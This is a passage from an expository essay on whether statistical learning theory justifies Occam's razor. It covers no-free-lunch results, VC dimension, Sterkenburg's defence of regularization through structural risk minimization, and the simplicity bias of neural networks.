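A learner has to prefer some rules to others. If all labellings of the forager's mushrooms were equally likely, every learner would on average be wrong about half of the kinds it hadn't seen. This is a version of the *no-free-lunch theorem*. In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos used such results against the razor, arguing that for every domain where the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another where the reverse is true.

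Preferences among infinitely many hypotheses can't be completely arbitrary, as the forum post *What is an anti-Occamian prior* explains. If a hypothesis has a probability of 0.01%, at most 9,999 others can be as probable, since the total can't exceed 1. Only finitely many hypotheses have any given length, so beyond some length every hypothesis is less probable than this one. In the long run, every prior therefore favours short descriptions, but the length at which this begins could be 10^361 bits. The same argument applies to any other measure that puts finitely many hypotheses at each level.

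Sterkenburg defends a middle position. He accepts that the theory gives no reason to prefer a simple individual hypothesis, and treats simplicity as a property of the *class* of hypotheses the learner considers. A class is simple if it has low capacity, which he measures by its VC dimension. Unlike description length, VC dimension stays the same when we rewrite the hypotheses in another language. But it doesn't always match our intuitions about simplicity. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but they can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way, so the class has infinite VC dimension. Shalizi's list of 38 gigantic rules counts as simple, since a class of 38 rules can't have a VC dimension above 5.

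He gives a *means-ends* argument. If we want a guarantee that the learner will find nearly the best hypothesis in its class, the class must have a finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee, which is a reason to keep the class simple. The guarantee is *model-relative*, because the best hypothesis in the class may still be bad. Taken to the extreme, the advice would lead to a class with a single hypothesis and nothing left to learn, so what we already know about the subject has to limit how far we simplify.

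This first argument is of little use to someone who wants to consider very many hypotheses. Its sequel, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), therefore defends *regularization*, the practice of accepting a worse fit in exchange for simplicity. The learner arranges its hypotheses in a sequence of classes with increasing capacity and uses structural risk minimization, which penalizes later classes more.

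One objection is that this works only if the truth lies early in the sequence, so the argument assumes what it should prove. *Simple Models in Complex Worlds* (Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco, 2022) examines this objection by comparing a learner that penalizes complexity with one that doesn't. By Sterkenburg's summary, the learner with the penalty has the better bound if the data come from the simple class, and the learner without it has the better bound if they come from the complex class. He cautions that these bounds are upper limits, so they don't prove that a preference for simplicity slows learning in a complex world. The philosopher John Norton goes further and holds that talk of simplicity merely stands in for background facts about the subject.

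Sterkenburg argues that betting on simplicity is favourable even for someone with no opinion about whether the truth is simple. He considers a sequence of 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. At 95% confidence, his formula gives a margin of error 44% smaller than treating them as one big class if the best hypothesis is in class 25, and 2% larger if it is only in class 100. The margin is smaller for 95 of the 100 classes.

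The forager can make the same bet with codewords. With 1,000 questions, a numbered list of conjunctions requires 22,065 mushrooms for any target. Suppose she uses the first bit of each codeword to choose between this list and a language that names a rule's conditions one by one. A target with three conditions then takes 44 bits and needs 703 mushrooms. A target with hundreds of conditions needs at most 22,079, 14 more than with the list alone.

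If the bet fails, the learner will often find out. When it picks a rule from an early class, the rule's training error is a good guide to its true error, so a low training error is reassuring and a high one is a reason to start again. If the learner has to go far down the sequence to find a rule, that suggests the sequence didn't suit the problem. Sterkenburg quotes Peter Grünwald's remark that a strategy can be "clever" or "stupid" but not true or false, and concludes that regularization is a sensible method whether or not the world is simple.

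This justifies a more modest principle than the razor, that a learner should put hypotheses in some order before the data arrive and require better evidence for the later ones. It doesn't determine the order. The forager could just as well use her extra bit to switch to Shalizi's 38 rules, and she would lose the same 14 mushrooms if the target weren't among them. She has a reason to bet on rules with few conditions only because what she knows about mushrooms leads her to expect most of the questions to be irrelevant. Sterkenburg grants that the guarantees are better when the order matches the truth. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni, who wrote about the same method in 2007, preferred to say that it trades fit against "something else".

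He limits the argument to prediction from random samples with a stable distribution, and he reports a consensus that statistical methods of this kind can't explain why astronomers should have preferred Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's. He also doesn't claim that the argument covers neural networks that predict well without explicit regularization.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis think that such networks are biased towards simplicity anyway. They cite Mingard and others, who found that networks are strongly biased towards functions with low Kolmogorov complexity and do badly on the great majority of functions, which are complex. If so, the networks succeed because the data people care about are highly structured. When the target has a short description, the theorem guarantees good predictions to a learner that chooses short descriptions, but no theorem about sampling can explain why so many targets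 have short descriptions.
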